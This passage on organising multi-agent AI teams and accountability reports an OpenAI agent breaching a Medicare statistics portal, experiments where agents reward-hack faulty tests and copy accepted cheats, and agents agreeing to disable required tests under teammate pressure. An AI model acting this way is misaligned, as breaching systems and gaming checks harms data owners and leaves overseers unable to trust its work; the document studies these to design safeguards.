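Most comparisons of agent teams change several things at once, as Dochkina's protocols did. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, July 2026) separated the roles in a team from the procedure that combines the members' work. The study used recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2, and benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming and questions that require several facts.

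Three teams of agents with different sets of roles scored 50%, 60% and 70% on arithmetic problems when they voted on the answer. When they debated, the same teams scored 90%, 80% and 70%, reversing their order. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best roles depend on the procedure. This may be true, but chance could explain much of the pattern. Each score comes from ten problems, and in a separate test, three teams that were identical in every way that could affect the answer still differed by about 17 percentage points in a typical run.

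The researchers also labelled one agent "Accountable" and moved the label between agents. Voting and debate did not use the label, so it could not affect them. In a third procedure, the labelled agent wrote the final answer. Moving the label from a GLM agent to a DeepSeek agent in that procedure raised the score on multi-fact questions from 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose in all three repeats, but scores varied by a similar amount in a comparison where the label changed nothing.

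The label probably had its effect by changing which model did the work, so calling an agent responsible for a result is unlikely to improve the result by itself. No procedure in the study beat the best single model working alone, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' advice to add agents sparingly.

### When groups of agents do better

Groups can do much better when they have enough computation and can tell whether they are making progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were given a shared directory and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately.

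In another test, agents tried to write the smallest program that could accurately recognise handwritten digits. Four agents that could communicate got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution. An agent that found a way to save space could tell the others, and all of them could measure the result. Park and colleagues warn that agents working separately may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

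### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

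Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. According to DAPLab (2026), the platform organises a project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof and choose one without asking the other agents what they were doing. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities.

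Anthropic repeated the proof in November with a newer model and a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They submitted their proofs to a common store, where an automatic grader checked them.

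A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so they could not have coordinated by each talking to all the others. With a shared database, each agent needs only one connection. Kim and colleagues expected communication to become a serious obstacle in much smaller groups, but they studied agents that coordinated mostly through messages and had a small, fixed budget.

The 28.7 hours aren't directly comparable with the 11 days, because Anthropic gave the second team 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the first team had already proved. Dividing up the problem well is a large part of coordination, and some of that work was done before the second team began.

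The largest project of this kind is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a checked version with 43.1 million lines.

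Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial plan with 108 milestones, which appears in Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. During the project, a flaw came to light in a published argument, so the planned route to one theorem would not work. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon helped repair the flaw. Even with automatic checking, people were useful for resolving a problem with the plan.

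### Why automatic checking makes coordination easier

An agent can use a checked theorem after reading only its statement, without knowing who proved it, how careful they were or what they discussed. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof before other agents can build on it, so a mistake wastes only one agent's time.

This matters most when the work forms long chains. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University project on part of the same classification. The project's longest chain had 458 levels. If each level had a 99% chance of being right and nobody checked any of them, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of being right (0.99⁴⁵⁸).

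FormaTheoria ran independent tasks at the same time, but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times faster than running everything in sequence. The system also recorded failed approaches so that agents would not repeat them, and stopped to refer doubtful cases to people.

Software tests provide a weaker check of the same kind. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had two versions of its agent system build a database program from its documentation, with the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of a set of hidden tests in four hours. The old version went so badly wrong that the company paused it before the second hour. Better organisation made a large difference, which the tests made easy to see.

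Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can confirm that a refund matches the price of an order, but not that a customer is telling the truth or that an apology is suitably worded. A mistake may go unnoticed until the customer complains weeks later, after other people and agents have relied on it. Even Lean checks only whether a proof supports a statement, so someone still has to make sure that it is the right statement.

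The mathematical projects therefore show that very large teams of agents can coordinate when the parts of the work are separate and a computer can check each one. They are weak evidence that 1,000 agents could run a customer-service department. A manager can still look for the parts of a job that a computer can check and have people concentrate on the rest.

### A second team at the retailer

Suppose the retailer adds a returns team, which collects faulty goods, inspects them and claims money back from suppliers. Marta is its lead link. Daniel inspects the goods and is the elected rep link. Three agents arrange couriers, update the stock records and contact suppliers.

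The teams' work is mostly separate. The courier agent doesn't need to know how the payment agent sends money. But the teams depend on each other when an item costs more than £100, because Daniel must then inspect it before the retailer refunds the customer.

The retailer may also have too many agents already. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. A refund takes a short sequence of steps, more like the Minecraft tasks than the financial ones, so a single agent might handle intake and assessment better than two. Karim could test this on last month's requests. The payment agent should still be separate from whichever agent approves claims.

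Ruth, Karim, Marta and Daniel act as links, representing their teams in the wider customer-service circle. The two teams have 12 members, who would form 66 pairs if they all dealt with one another. With the links, only 35 of those pairs need to deal with each other. The links discuss priorities, recurring problems and rules that affect both teams, but don't pass on individual cases.

The links between teams should be people for now. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble as long-term peers with goals of their own. A link's role is much closer to that of a peer, because a link has to represent one team's interests to another. Agents can prepare figures for the links to use.

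**A shared record.** Individual cases go into a record that both teams can read. Each entry has one owner, and software checks what it can:

| Entry | Who can change it | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message and order number | Intake agent | The order exists |
| Decision, amount and conditions | Assessment agent, or Karim for a disputed case | The amount is no more than the customer paid |
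| Location of the parcel | Courier agent | It matches the courier's tracking |
| Inspection result and photographs | Daniel | It is present before any refund above £100 |
| Payment | Payment agent | The order's total refund is no more than the approved amount |

Agents read the original entry instead of another agent's summary, so a condition such as "refund only if the heater is broken" doesn't have to be passed on correctly through three handovers. Either team can change its own working methods at any time. Both teams depend on the shared entries, so changes to those go through the customer-service circle one at a time, as in FormaTheoria.

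**The teams need a person who resolves conflicts.** Suppose a customer returns a £180 coffee machine that no longer heats water. The assessment agent has approved a refund if the inspection confirms the fault. Daniel finds that the heater has failed, but he blames limescale and thinks the customer should have cleaned the machine. Karim's rules don't mention limescale, and the teams disagree about the refund even though every automatic check passes.

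The customer-service circle gives Helen, who belongs to neither team, a role with authority over disputes between them. In a vote, the refund team's three people could outvote the returns team's two. A coach might help the teams agree, but the customer would have to wait. The payment agent holds the refund, and Helen decides within one working day and records her reason. If limescale keeps causing disputes, Karim or Daniel can propose a rule about it.

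Helen could become a bottleneck, as Joan could. The number of disputes that reach her is a useful measure of how well the teams have divided their work and written their rules.

### Which findings about coordination apply to agents

| Finding about people | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|
| Communication grows faster than the number of members | Applies to agents that coordinate by message, though a shared record can avoid much of it |
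| Information gets lost as it passes between teams | Applies to agents, so they should be able to read the original |
| Less hierarchy suits tasks that don't depend on one another | Applies to agents, on the evidence of the financial and Minecraft tasks |
| Autonomy can make people put in more effort | Applies only to the people in the team |
| A peer with authority can settle disputes without a manager | Untested when the peer is an agent, so the role should go to a person |

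## Deciding who answers for an agent's work

Helen can decide whether the customer with the broken coffee machine gets a refund. If she decides wrongly, someone has to explain the mistake to the customer, and someone, perhaps a different person, has to pay for it. When an agent makes the mistake, it isn't obvious who should do either.

### Three meanings of accountability

"Accountability" can mean three things. The first is holacracy's narrow sense, an activity that others may expect of a role. The second is the duty to explain what happened. The third is bearing the consequences, such as losing pay or a job, or compensating someone. Answerability covers the second and third, but they often fall on different people. A shop assistant may have to explain why a heater failed while the manufacturer pays for it.

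In a managerial hierarchy, all three meet in the manager. An organisation without managers has to decide separately where each of them goes.

Holacracy covers the first in great detail, since every role lists its accountabilities. It covers part of the second, because role-holders must give a reason when they decline a request, and anyone who goes beyond their role must explain it afterwards. It covers much less of the third. A lead link can take a role away from someone, but losing one role out of seven is a mild penalty. Pay, dismissal and compensation depend mostly on employment contracts and the law.

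A company that credits holacracy with making its people accountable may therefore mean only that it wrote better role descriptions, and even that is uncertain. The holacracy employees surveyed by Weirauch and colleagues reported fewer unnecessary or misplaced tasks, but an employee told Sua-Ngam-Iam and Kühl that many colleagues didn't know which roles they held. Both findings concern the first meaning of accountability. Neither study measured whether people could get explanations more easily, or whether the right person bore the consequences of a mistake.

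### Contracts between colleagues

Morning Star, the tomato processor, comes closer to covering all three. Lee and Edmondson describe the system it began to develop in the 1990s. Employees voluntarily sign contracts with one another, called Colleague Letters of Understanding. Each contract sets out a person's responsibilities, activities and goals, and the metrics for judging their performance. The parties renegotiate it at least once a year. Elected committees settle pay and resolve conflicts between employees.

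A Morning Star contract names the colleague who expects the work, whereas a holacracy accountability is something unnamed "others" may expect, which can mean nobody in particular. If a mechanic promises to keep a sorting machine running for 95% of the season and manages 80%, the operator who signed the contract knows whom to ask and can cite the agreed figure. The committees then let the company impose consequences without a boss.

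The committees' authority also differs from a manager's. Lee and Edmondson note that members of a cooperative can revoke the authority of the leaders they elect, while subordinates cannot revoke a manager's. Morning Star's employees likewise choose the people who set their pay. Having that choice may make an unwelcome decision easier to accept, but it could also make committee members reluctant to offend the people who elect them.

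Contracts between two people have a weakness: they can ignore a third person they affect. A mechanic and an operator may agree on a maintenance schedule that suits them both but delays the truck drivers. The system also depends on employees wanting good relations with colleagues they will have to negotiate with again next year.

The refund team could borrow the format for its agents. An agreement between the assessment and payment agents might require every approval to state an amount, a condition and an expiry date, with a target of 99% of approvals including all three. Karim could check the figure each month. But neither agent would gain by keeping the agreement or lose by breaking it, so only Karim could enforce it, by changing their instructions.

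### What an agent can lose

People keep commitments partly because others can make them regret it if they don't. This works only on people who care about their reputation, feel shame or want to keep their job. Agents have shown little sign of these motives. In the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, poor ratings from other agents barely changed how much an agent gave in the next round.

A team can still respond to an agent's mistake, and some of the responses look like sanctions. Each of them does only part of what a sanction does:

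| Purpose of a sanction on a person | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Stop the same person repeating the mistake | Correct the instructions, or have the developer retrain the model |
| Keep that person away from work they do badly | Restrict the agent's permissions or withdraw it |
| Make people careful before anything goes wrong | None that works reliably |
| Compensate whoever suffered | None, because the agent owns nothing |

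Correction can work better on an agent than on a person, since a changed instruction reaches every copy at once. The last two rows are harder to fill. If the payment agent withholds a refund and the customer misses a rent payment, withdrawing the agent doesn't help the customer. Someone with money has to compensate them, which in practice means the retailer. The retailer may then have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract.

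### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal, made the server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

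Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company reported a "security vulnerability" to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

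| Period | Length | Who was waiting for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days | Everyone, for OpenAI to find it |
| OpenAI's documentation until its email | At least 29 days | The Australian government, for OpenAI to report it |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | Ministers, for their own officials |

OpenAI sent its email after about 90% of the 92 days had passed. The government's own inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C)'s *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks. Officials were slow to consider the incident's wider implications because they weren't sure whether it was a new kind of incident.

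The duty to explain the unauthorised access fell on OpenAI rather than the agent, and the company eventually accepted it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

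Settling who bears the consequences has been much harder. Services Australia bore the first ones, since its staff had to investigate the breach and secure the system. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts want OpenAI to face charges. OpenAI maintains that the breach was unintentional, which matters if an offence requires intent.

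The review's recommendations therefore include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A company would be at fault for not stopping the harm, so a prosecutor would not have to find an employee who wanted the agent to break in. The offence would also give companies a reason to supervise their agents before any harm occurs, which penalising an agent could not do.

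None of this was law by the end of November 2026. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but these call only for officials to consider compulsory reporting, with no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" as well.

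A company that uses someone else's agent can avoid some of this uncertainty through its contract with the supplier. The retailer's contract could require the supplier to report any unauthorised act by the agent to a named person within two days of discovering it, and state who pays for the investigation.

### Can training or records replace sanctions?

One reply is that agents don't need sanctions because training changes their behaviour more directly. Developers reward some behaviour in training and penalise the rest, so a model can learn to avoid an action without fearing anything. If the purpose of punishment is to change behaviour, training ought to work better.

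The reply is fairly persuasive about preventing repeats, provided that someone notices the mistake and can retrain the model, which a retailer usually can't. Retraining also doesn't compensate anyone for the harm already done. And an agent can do harm while it is still being trained. OpenAI said in its apology that the unauthorised access to Australian websites happened "during internal training and evaluation", so Services Australia was harmed by the process that was supposed to make such behaviour less likely.

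Another reply is that if the software logs everything an agent does, people can audit the logs to find mistakes and trace their causes, which is often impossible with a person's unrecorded decisions. But records help only if someone reads them and can act on what they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its earlier runs, up to eight weeks after it happened.

Training and records help most when some person or company will suffer if they fail. The PM&C review similarly argues that developers have market incentives to build more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct.

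### Why naming a person is not enough

Many organisations respond to this problem by naming a human who answers for each agent. That person needs enough time to check the agent's work, enough information to recognise a problem, and the power to stop it. Someone who lacks any of these will take the blame for harm they could not have prevented, an arrangement Tomašev and colleagues warn against.

If OpenAI had named one employee to answer for all its internal runs, the Australian government would have had someone to summon, but the breach would have happened in the same way. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and a person who spent one second on each of a billion runs would need almost 32 years without a break.

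Services Australia had staff responsible for the inbox, and they followed their procedure, which was to check it once a day. The inbox also received tip-offs from the public. Making those staff answer for the delay would be unfair unless somebody had first given them a quicker way to recognise an urgent message.

At the retailer, Joan controls the refund budget, so people may assume she answers for every wrong payment. She has time to check a small sample each afternoon and to review larger payments when a review is worth the effort. She can see the approval record, but whether she can stop a payment depends on the payment software. If refunds leave the account within a minute, she can only find mistakes after the money has gone.

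Ruth can test this with a drill. She sets up a harmless test refund, tells Joan it is wrong, and times how long Joan takes to stop it. If the retailer holds payments for four hours and Joan needs ten minutes, she can reasonably answer for stopping a payment that someone has reported, but not if she has to ask the finance department and it replies the next day. Joan's role should state what she answers for, such as checking the sample and acting on reports, and leave out errors she had no practical chance of catching.

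When nobody in the team has the time, information and power to prevent a kind of harm, the retailer as a whole has to answer for it, because the retailer chose to use the agent and can pay for more checks or stop using it.

### A fixed record for a changing team

Tracing responsibility is harder when the team keeps changing. Dochkina's agents took new roles for every task, so by the time a customer complained, a team that worked this way might no longer have an assessment agent to examine. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes letting the structure change freely while keeping a permanent record of who authorised each piece of work and who did it.

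In this design, software assembles a temporary group of agents for each task. Each agent receives a lease, which is a grant of authority that names the agent and the task, sets a budget and expires. The lease separates permission, which covers what the agent can read, use and write to, from privilege, which covers the changes its decisions can make, such as approving a payment or stopping a task. When the task ends, the group dissolves and every lease ends.

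The log stays. It records the agent, the task, the lease, the time, the version of the rules in force, the claims the agent made and pointers to its evidence. It leaves out the model's private reasoning. Agents can't write to the log, edit it or delete from it. An ordinary program adds an entry after checking four conditions:

- the entry has the required format;
- the agent's lease is still active;
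- the lease authorises this action;
- the facts that the action depends on are true, for example that nobody has already refunded the order.

If any condition fails, the action doesn't take effect. If an agent writes that it has Joan's approval but there is no matching lease, the payment will not go out.

Zhu also divides agents into three groups so that no group controls a whole decision. Operators do the work but can't approve it. Reviewers can approve or reverse the work, but see a case only when the system gives it to them. Supervisors can inspect almost everything and halt a task, but can't change the work or choose what replaces it.

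As Tomašev and colleagues propose, the approval an action needs depends on how much damage it could do and whether someone can reverse it. Changes that are hard to reverse need either a second, independent approval or a human's approval. When people are offline, only routine, reversible work continues. A person can always cancel every lease at once, even if the record system has failed.

Zhu keeps a feature of human organisations only if it was meant to address a constraint that agents also have. The design therefore drops status and careers but keeps the separation of powers, because both people and agents can miss mistakes when checking their own work.

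Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but does not claim that it outperforms other arrangements. The guarantee holds only if every tool and password goes through the checking program. If the payment agent also has the password for the bank's website, it can pay someone without leaving a record. Reviewers and supervisors built on the same model may miss the same mistakes. The records cost money to keep and can expose sensitive information, which would matter for a retailer that holds customers' complaints and addresses.

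One of Zhu's measures helps with the password problem. It is the share of important changes that have a valid lease and evidence:

A = changes with a valid lease and evidence ÷ all changes

The denominator has to come from outside the log, because the log won't include actions that bypassed it. Joan can use the bank statement. If it lists 1,200 refunds in a month and the log accounts for 1,188, A is 99%, and she should look at the other twelve first.

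### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose a customer asks to return an unwanted toaster that cost £46. The payment agent sends the money, and Joan later picks the case for her afternoon sample. She sees that the customer bought the toaster 45 days earlier, while the rules allow 30. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 15:10 | Return period for unwanted goods falls from 60 days to 30 (rules version 12) | Consent of Ruth, Karim and Joan |
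| Wednesday, 09:02 | Intake agent matches the request to an order placed 45 days earlier | Lease for this case |
| Wednesday, 09:04 | Assessment agent approves £46 under rules version 11 | Lease for this case |
| Wednesday, 09:05 | Payment agent sends £46 | Lease for payments up to £50, with an approval on record |
| Thursday, 14:30 | Joan marks the refund as wrong | Control of the refund budget |

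Joan works backwards from the payment. The payment agent followed its written role, since it found an approval, the amounts matched and nobody had paid the order before. The assessment agent applied its rules correctly, but they were out of date. The intake agent found the right order. So the first error was that the assessment agent's instructions were never updated to version 12.

Karim's role is to write the rules, but no role includes loading them into the agents' instructions. Karim assumed that the software loaded them, and Ruth assumed that Karim did.

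The version number lets Joan search for every approval since Monday afternoon that used version 11. She finds six refunds, including the one for the toaster, for goods bought more than 30 days earlier. They total £210. Without the number, the team would probably have blamed the assessment agent and might have replaced its model, but the new model would have made the same mistake using the same old rules.

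The three meanings of accountability lead to three different actions. Karim proposes a new accountability for his own role, "loading each new version of the rules before it takes effect". Ruth explains the mistake to the wider customer-service circle. The retailer bears the £210, because the customers asked honestly and were told yes. The agents only need to be given the new rules.

The team can also turn the lesson into one of the four conditions, so the program rejects any approval made under an outdated version. This is more reliable than asking the assessment agent to be careful.

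If the toaster had cost £80, the log would have recorded that Joan approved the case and when, but not whether she had looked at the purchase date or that she had 60 other cases waiting. Someone would still have to ask her, and she would be more likely to answer honestly if the team wanted to know what went wrong before deciding whom to blame.

### Which findings about answerability apply to agents

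| Finding about people | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|
| Work that no role covers goes wrong without anyone noticing | Applies to agents, so the people who maintain their instructions need written roles too |
| People keep commitments to protect their reputation, pay or job | Applies only to the people in the team, and to the companies that build and use agents |
| Someone who has made a mistake and faced the consequences is less likely to repeat it | Appears in agents from a different cause, since a changed instruction or retraining does the work |
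| Expecting to explain a decision makes people more careful | Untested, so people should check an agent's explanation against the record |
| Responsibility without time, information or power prevents nothing | Applies to agents as well, like the security agent that marked a package "BLOCK" but couldn't stop the release |

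## Watching for informal influence

The refund team's log records that Joan approved a payment, but not whether she made up her own mind or did what she thought Ruth wanted. Self-managing organisations have found that some people keep far more influence than others after the managers have gone. Agents complicate this because they copy one another and defer to people, and people defer to them.

### Unequal influence at Springest

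Holacracy gives ordinary roles an equal say in their circle's meetings, but some people hold roles in many more circles than others. Wurm and colleagues measured this difference using Springest's record of role changes, which covers 186 people and about 2,600 days.

For each person, the researchers added up the days spent in each circle. Someone who belonged to three circles for 100 days each would have 300 circle-days. Only people with a role in a circle can take part in its meetings, so more circle-days mean more chances to influence decisions.

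About 75 people had 1,250 circle-days or fewer, and only a few individuals had more than 10,000. One person had 26,566.

This measure mixes the number of circles with length of service. An employee who stayed in one circle for the whole period would have about 2,600 circle-days, and so would a newcomer who spent 260 days in ten circles, though the newcomer would have a say in ten times as many circles. Springest grew from a start-up during these years, so many of its people had little time to build up a high total. But long service can't fully explain the highest figure, because even someone who was there throughout would need to belong to about ten circles at once to reach it. Dividing each person's circle-days by their days at the company would give a fairer comparison.

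Wurm and colleagues had no similar data from a conventional company, so they can't say whether holacracy made influence more equal than it would have been under managers. They also measured opportunities to influence decisions, not informal power. A respected engineer who belongs to one circle may have more sway over the whole company than someone who sits silently in ten.

### Deference to former managers

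Michael Lee, who planned the surveys for Washington State's trial, studied informal power directly. For *Enacting Decentralized Authority* (2024), he spent 18 months following CashCo, an American maker of hardware for handling physical and digital currency, starting six weeks after it switched to holacracy. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he spent a week there every month for the first six months, then visited less often. Between visits he interviewed people and watched meetings remotely.

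Employees still treated their former managers as if they had authority. Many were unwilling to make decisions, and the former managers weren't ready to give up control. Valkiainen saw much the same at another company and attributed it to learned helplessness. Lee focused on what colleagues did together to counter it.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Dismantle Hierarchies in Teams* describes two kinds of practice that helped, "bounding authority" and "grounding authority". People bounded authority by making clear who could decide what and drawing everyone's attention to those limits. They grounded it by treating a decision as coming from a role instead of a person. CashCo also kept its rules on an online platform and updated them constantly.

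Suppose Ruth managed the refund team before it became a circle, and Joan asks her whether to raise the daily cap. Ruth could make clear where her authority ends by answering that the budget belongs to Joan's role. When Ruth does have authority, such as over priorities, she could say she is speaking as lead link, so her colleagues know which of her opinions they have to follow.

Lee found that these practices were hard to sustain because they took time, concentration and emotional effort. Ruth would often find it easier just to answer the question. Lee studied one company in order to develop a theory, so his study can't show how much each practice helped.

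### What software can enforce

Software can take over much of the work of bounding authority. The payment system can block every refund above £50 that lacks Joan's approval, however tired everyone is and whoever is asking. If Ruth has no permission to approve refunds, she can't approve one even in a crisis. The system can also help to ground authority by labelling an approval "refund budget role" instead of "Joan".

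But a permission controls only who can carry out an action. If Joan asks Ruth what to do and then gives the approval herself, the system records it as valid. Many decisions also involve no action that the system can restrict. When Karim writes the rule on what counts as damage, no permission can stop him from writing what he thinks Ruth would prefer. Somebody still has to tell a former manager that a decision is no longer theirs, and this was probably the most tiring part at CashCo.

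### Cheating that spreads between agents

No role in the refund team allows one agent to loosen another's rules, but an agent might do so by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

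The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore gave only partial protection while other agents could still read it. Agents also cheated without seeing a bad example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and weren't told this.

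Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

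In a smaller experiment, the habit did carry over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so restarting an agent may remove most of the effect.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

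A person who copies a colleague's shortcut may want to fit in, or may conclude that the shortcut is allowed. Vaid thinks agents do something close to the second, taking the "accepted" label as permission. The cheat also gives them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Neither explanation requires an agent to care what its teammates think. It made no difference when the cheating agent recommended its method in the chat (53 of 84 agents cheated with the recommendation and 54 of 84 without it), which is hard to reconcile with ordinary peer pressure.

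All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The retailer's shared record could spread a shortcut in the same way. Suppose the assessment agent attaches a stock photograph of a kettle because the customer's picture is missing, and the payment goes through. Every agent that reads the case can then see that a stock photograph was accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents can't see. Karim could also hide rejected cases from the agents, though nobody has tested whether this helps.

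### Pressure from teammates and titles

Agents can also give in to direct requests from teammates. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had a teammate ask for approval to disable a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it agreed in only 8%, so the increase came from the teammates' support rather than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed.

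Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. A team whose tests show that a model resists one kind of influence should not assume that the model will resist others.

Titles can also create a ranking among agents. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small, older model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and reconsider. He called one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior in 24%. When he paired models of different ability, the weaker one deferred in 78% of trials, whatever its title.

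Who makes a request may matter less than whether anyone makes it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that agents conformed to a stated norm 80–88% of the time, with no clear difference between a casual remark from peers and an order from executives. The refund team should therefore leave words like "senior" out of its agents' roles and casual opinions out of the files they read.

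### People who defer to agents

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and the option of consulting an AI. Hidden instructions made the AI right on some problems and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working without help were right about 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71% when the AI was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong.

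In the first of the three experiments, people who consulted the AI followed more than 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its incorrect advice. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that participants across the whole study overruled the AI's faulty reasoning only 19.7% of the time. Access to the AI also made people more confident in their answers, even when its advice was wrong.

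Other studies found people less trusting. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some, and they generally did better with the AI. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were sometimes too cautious and ignored correct advice, but they also abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when two AIs agreed on a wrong one. The reviewers and quiz players probably had more knowledge to check the AI's answers against, whereas reasoning puzzles of this kind usually have a wrong answer that looks right.

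Joan knows the refund budget well, so she may be closer to the reviewers. But she shouldn't take much comfort from two agents agreeing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 348 people, found that people were more accurate with advice from a small panel of AIs than from a single AI, but a larger panel brought no further improvement.

Agents can also influence people through the words they use. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with members paired at random each time. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, but about 36% of the underlying ideas (by the paper's own ratio), close to their share of the group. When they made up three-quarters, they supplied all of the ideas.

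The agents started with similar descriptions because they shared a model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. People at first resisted phrases that they thought came from an AI, but adopted them as they became the group's norm. Four of the refund team's seven members are agents, so if the agents draft every proposal, Karim's rules may gradually come to use their categories instead of his. Describing a shape has no consequences, though, so Karim would have more reason than the people in the experiment to keep his own wording where it affects customers.

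### Agents that defer to people

An agent may abandon a correct decision because a person doubts it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models 365 tasks in which the agent's work was correct but someone or something blamed that work for a later problem. The agent couldn't check the claim from where it was, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. Agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in 60% with MiniMax-M2.7.

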